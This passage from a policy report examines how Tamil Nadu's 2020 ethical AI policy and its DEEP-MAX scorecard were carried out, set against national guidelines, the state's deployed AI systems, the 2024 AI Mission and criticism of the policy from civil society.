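By the end of 2021 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was becoming the lead agency on AI, according to ORF's *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*, an article from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a committee to draft the India AI Governance Guidelines, which came out that November. The government's press office summarises them in PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). They rest on seven principles, or "sutras":

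1. trust is the foundation
2. people first
3. innovation over restraint
4. fairness and equity
5. accountability
6. understandable by design
7. safety, resilience and sustainability

Most of TAM-DEF has a counterpart in the sutras. No sutra is devoted to privacy or misuse, but the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives privacy a statutory basis that a state executive order could not. The committee covers malicious uses, such as AI-enabled misinformation and cyberattacks, under risk mitigation. The seventh sutra also calls for environmentally responsible AI, which Tamil Nadu's policy hardly addresses.

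The third sutra is less compatible with the state's approach. The committee prefers responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint", other things being equal, and a department that wants to move quickly could cite this as a reason not to wait for a DEEP-MAX score. That reading would be selective, because the committee also wants mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors.

The national guidance goes further than the state's on what happens after something goes wrong. PIB lists recommendations for accessible complaints procedures, liability that varies with each party's function and risk, and a national system for reporting AI incidents. National programmes also provide much of what Tamil Nadu promised start-ups through a sandbox and an open data platform. They offer a platform with over 9,500 datasets and subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips on which developers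 train AI models.

The guidelines offer state buyers much less. PIB's summary mentions procurement only as a reason to train officials and build technical capacity in the public sector. It contains no scoring method, pass mark or test to apply before a purchase, and the guidelines' practical advice is for industry and regulators. The committee wants the IndiaAI Safety Institute to develop draft standards, evaluation metrics and testing methods, and it lists common standards, including one on fairness, as a medium-term task. TNeGA could build DEEP-MAX's missing test sets on such standards, but the guidelines themselves give Tamil Nadu departments nothing to use in place of the state's binary scorecard.

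## What was done with the policy, and what critics said

The IT Department publishes a policy note with each year's budget request, describing TNeGA's work in some detail. The 2021–22 note lists a security audit of 72 official websites and applications and 19,000 email accounts that TNeGA had set up for civil servants. But its chapter on TNeGA does not mention DEEP-MAX or the AI policy, which was then a year old.

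The policy and standards section of the following year's note covers a new data policy, rules for official websites and a set of technical standards, but not the AI policy (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2022). The note also lists ten functions of CEET, the unit that departments are supposed to consult before buying AI. These functions include prototypes, workshops and research papers, but not advice on purchases or help with scoring.

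The technical standards offer a model for a firmer approach. They cover data and cybersecurity, some are mandatory, and a committee under TNeGA's chief executive is to check every tender for compliance. The note does not describe adding a DEEP-MAX score to that check, which would have required departments to produce one before they could buy.

### The systems the state put into use

TNeGA continued to build AI systems after the order, but no public record of a DEEP-MAX score has turned up for any of them. A department could have scored a system and kept the result in its own files, though the policy promised scores that the public could look up.

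The cataract-screening app e-Paarvai is the best test of whether officials followed the policy, because much of its expansion came after the order. TNeGA tried the app in three districts, had extended it to 14 by the time of the 2021–22 note, and to 34 by the spring of 2022. It was meant to find cataracts early, since many patients came to a district hospital only when the disease was advanced. Misra and Gupta write that volunteers and high-school students can do the screening.

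That makes the app cheap to extend, but it also raises questions the scorecard was meant to address, such as who keeps the images and whether the app works equally well in every district. Neither note gives the number of people the app has screened or the number of cataracts it misses. A missed case could cause harm, because someone wrongly told they have no cataract may put off seeing a doctor. The app won a national award from NASSCOM, the software industry's trade body.

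TNeGA began using the face-recognition attendance system for its own staff in November 2020, two months after the order. By the spring of 2022, the state electricity and fibre-network companies and two organisations in Kanyakumari district were using it too, and TNeGA had a new version ready for statewide use. The notes list no schools among the users, although Misra and Gupta mention a school attendance system.

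The policy's wording would let an official argue that a staff system never has a "public roll-out" and so needs no score. That reading would leave out employees, who cannot easily refuse a face scan.

The notes include no error rates for TNeGA's chatbots or for the crop-pest app, which covered pests in paddy and disease in maize. By 2022 TNeGA was also developing an app to record young children's growth and nutrition, and planned to use the data to predict malnutrition in children up to age five. It had finished a feasibility study on detecting tuberculosis.

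Some of TNeGA's most consequential work may not count as AI. The agency compared old-age pension records with dates of death and helped to identify who qualified for a waiver of loans against jewellery. The Government of Tamil Nadu reported that this kind of checking had saved crores of rupees (a crore is 10 million), but not how many matches were wrong. The policy defines AI so loosely that it is unclear whether a record-matching program needs a score, even though such a program could harm pensioners by wrongly listing them as dead.

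### The ledger, the test data and open data

The ACTS-Blockchain, the planned public ledger of scores, had to wait for the state's general blockchain platform, Nambikkai Inaiyam. In 2019 the state expected that platform to cost about Rs 90 crore (900 million rupees), according to Inc42. The 2021–22 note still describes the platform in the future tense. A year later TNeGA was connecting departments to it and developing applications for education certificates and property registration.

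By 2025 the platform had secured millions of certificates and documents, according to the Tamil Nadu Information Technology and Digital Services Department's *Policy Note 2025-2026* (2025). The ledger therefore no longer needs to wait for the platform. The uses the state listed in 2022 range from temple records to handicraft certificates, but do not include AI scores.

Progress on the 0–10 scale also seems to have been slow. In their later chapter, Misra and Gupta wrote that creating the test data for it would still take "a lot of research". Misra had run TNeGA, so he would probably have mentioned the test data if it had been finished.

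The state did more on open data. Its portal had 31,585 datasets from 64 departments and agencies by the time of the 2021–22 note. In March 2022 the state adopted the Information Technology Department's *Tamil Nadu Data Policy 2022*, and TNeGA's chief executive became State Chief Data Officer. The role included much of the work that the AI policy had intended for an open data task force.

Developers need more than published datasets to train a model. In 2025 the IT minister, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, was still promising start-ups a platform of clean, standardised government data (DT Next, 2025). He said the state hoped to open the platform once it had standardised and analysed the data, with safeguards so that nobody could identify a person or household.

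### The AI Mission of 2024

On 9 October 2024 the state approved the Tamil Nadu AI Mission, a two-year programme to build AI for government and encourage its use. The Information Technology and Digital Services Department's *Formulation of Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission Document* (G.O. (Ms) No. 25, 2024) put TNeGA in charge and sanctioned Rs 13.93 crore (139.3 million rupees). Of this, Rs 8 crore was for software from outside developers, Rs 3.2 crore for computing and a laboratory, Rs 1.93 crore for staff and Rs 0.8 crore for events and training. The budget has no line for test data or for evaluating systems against ethical criteria.

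The order does not name the 2020 policy, and neither do the annex's chapters on the mission's aims, implementation and budget. One of the eight objectives in the 2024 plan is to "establish guidelines and regulations" for ethical AI, drawing on Indian and global practice. These are meant to cover bias, transparency, accountability and privacy, all of which the 2020 policy had already covered.

The gap matters most in the plan for buying software. TNeGA was to put four projects out to tender and judge bidders' technical strength mainly by their record of successful AI projects and the size of those projects. Its in-house team would review what the developers delivered, but the plan omits the satisfactory DEEP-MAX score that the 2020 policy calls for at this point.

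The plan calls for small pilots before full-scale use, ethics training for officials and explanations of AI-driven predictions. These sensible safeguards suggest that TNeGA was still interested in ethics. But it seems to have dropped the tool it had designed to check for ethical problems, at least from this document.

The plans again included a sandbox, which the 2020 policy had promised to start-ups. The mission would equip a laboratory of at least 3,000 square feet with ten computers, and buy two servers with Nvidia H100 processors for researchers and start-ups to use. It also proposed a "regulatory sandbox approach" for controlled experiments. Either the state had not built the earlier sandbox, or it had built one too small to meet the need.

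The similarity between the two orders has caused at least one mistake. A blog article on the website of the Government of India's National e-Governance Division cites G.O. 25 of 2024 as the source of the TAM-DEF and DEEP-MAX scoring, but the correct order is G.O. 24 of 2020. The article carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own, but readers may trust it because of where it appears. The error makes the policy look four years newer than it is and implies that the state renewed the scorecard when it approved the mission.

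### Predictive policing and social profiling

The 2024 annex includes predictive policing among the possible uses of AI. In predictive policing, software analyses past crimes to help the police decide where to send officers. The annex separately lists "crime record analysis" as one of 12 use cases. TNeGA classed that use case as complex, so the plan was to work on it in the second year with outside developers. These were proposals, and the order is not evidence that anyone built them.

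These police uses of AI are in tension with the 2020 policy, which tells designers to keep AI systems away from "social profiling", especially in law enforcement and crime prevention. They do not necessarily conflict with it, because a forecast about a street does not judge any individual. Misra and Gupta list planning police patrols as a use of AI in the same chapter that warns against social profiling. Analysing criminal records comes closer to profiling, because those records are about individuals.

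Forecasts about places can still treat groups unfairly. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a year, but the police patrol the first more heavily, so they record 60 offences there and 30 in the second. A program trained on these records would rate the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous and recommend even more patrols there, which would record more offences. If the neighbourhoods differ in caste or religion, one community would face more police attention for the same amount of crime, even though the program never used either as an input.

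An assessor using DEEP-MAX's question on equity could catch this only by asking how the police had gathered the records. Checking the program's forecasts against later records would not be enough, because the extra patrols would help make those forecasts come true. The 2024 plan does not explain how TNeGA would deal with the problem.

### New institutions in 2025 and 2026

The state's ambitions for AI have grown since the mission began. By May 2026 the department had become the Artificial Intelligence, Information Technology and Digital Services Department. Its secretary, Pradeep Yadav, said the government was working towards Tamil-language AI tools and datasets, according to *Tamil Nadu steps up AI ambitions with Tamil-language model plans* (Shivakumar, 2026). It was also exploring large language models for Tamil and investing in graphics processors. Good Tamil models would help address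 one of the policy's concerns, that AI serves people badly when there is little data about them.

The department also has a new minister, Kumar R. When he tabled the policy note for 2026–27, he named AI, digital governance, cybersecurity, fast internet, deep technology and jobs as priorities (Deccan Chronicle's *TN pushes AI, digital governance and high-speed connectivity*). On 25 August 2026 he announced further measures, including a Rs 50 crore fund for start-ups, researchers and others (Angel One's *Tamil Nadu Government Bets Big on Deep-Tech and AI*, 2026). The fund is more than three times the AI Mission's original two-year budget.

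The government now also uses AI in planning. *TiNAI (Tamil Nadu Land Use Information System)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a state platform that analyses data from several sectors to guide decisions on land use. The platform's findings could affect what people may build and where, so the audit trail required by the policy would be useful.

The largest change would be a state-owned AI company, TNAIV. According to DT Next's *AI Vision company to commercialise Tamil Nadu's AI assets*, it could run AI infrastructure commercially, invest in projects and hold shares in them. The AI Mission would continue alongside it as a not-for-profit company. The 2020 policy would apply to TNAIV because its scope includes state-controlled companies and the state's joint ventures.

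It would also add to the conflict of interest in the scoring system, because the state could profit from the sale of a product that one of its own departments was scoring. The policy does not require an outside assessor, which would be the obvious remedy.

### Is the 2020 policy still in force?

The policy is probably still in force, though its practical effect is doubtful. A Government Order normally stands until the government withdraws or replaces it, and the 2024 order did not do either. The Government of Tamil Nadu lists the policy in the State Planning Commission's online catalogue. The introduction to the 2025–26 policy note also describes TNeGA as implementing the state's AI policies, but does not name them.

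As IT minister, Thiaga Rajan said the state would soon publish policies on AI and deep technology, according to The Hindu's *State to unveil AI, Deep Tech policy, look at Deep Tech Fund*. It is unclear whether he meant the new AI policy to replace the 2020 policy.

Before the national AI summit in February 2026, the industries minister, T.R.B. Rajaa, told a conference on safe AI in Chennai that the state should be ready to "tweak policies as needed" rather than suffocate innovation. He also wanted citizens to be able to learn how AI models are built and what data developers train them on. DT Next's *TN's goal is to democratise AI access, says TRB Rajaa* quotes him at length but does not mention the 2020 policy, which already had provisions on transparency and training data.

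### How outsiders received it

Much of the early coverage was favourable. Krishnan called the policy the first of its kind in India before it had come out. Later, the privacy consultancy Tsaaro wrote in its article *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical AI Policy 2020* that the two frameworks ensure "rigorous evaluation and oversight". The article summarises the policy's text and gives no example of an evaluation, so it does not show how the policy works in practice.

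The main academic accounts of the framework are not independent either, because Misra, who devised it, is an author of all of them.

Three days after the order, the free-software group FSFTN responded more critically. It welcomed the attempt to regulate AI in public services and agreed that such systems must not be black boxes. But it asked the state to go beyond explanations and release the source code of AI systems used in e-governance under a free or open-source licence, so that programmers and citizens' groups could look for faults and help fix them.

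The demand is reasonable for software TNeGA writes itself, such as the pest app, because publishing it would not expose a supplier's trade secrets. It is harder to meet for bought products and for fraud detection, where published rules could help people cheat. Code alone would also reveal less than FSFTN hoped. A face-recognition system's behaviour depends largely on values learned from training data, so an outsider looking for bias would need to test the trained system on different groups of people. The state could allow such tests without publishing everything.

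FSFTN's strongest objection was that the policy does not address mass surveillance. It asked whether the police would use AI to "hunt down dissenters and protesters". The policy includes a score for misuse protection and would log changes to a police database of faces, but it has no rule about when the police may scan faces. Without such a rule, a system could recognise every group equally well, keep its data secure, log each search and still identify everyone at a lawful protest.

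The group also complained that India had no proper data protection law, which was true in 2020. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the central government issued the rules under it in November 2025. Under the timetable set then, most duties for organisations that handle personal data begin only in May 2027.

The Act also gives the state considerable freedom to use personal data. Section 7 lets public bodies use personal data to provide benefits, certificates and licences without fresh consent, if the person consented earlier or the data is in a government database that the central government has notified for this purpose. Section 17 lifts most of the Act's duties, though not the duty to keep data secure, when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It also lets the central government exempt whole agencies on grounds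 such as state security and public order.

The Act should therefore give some protection to patients whose eyes volunteers photograph for the cataract app, but much less to protesters whose faces the police scan, the case that worried FSFTN most.
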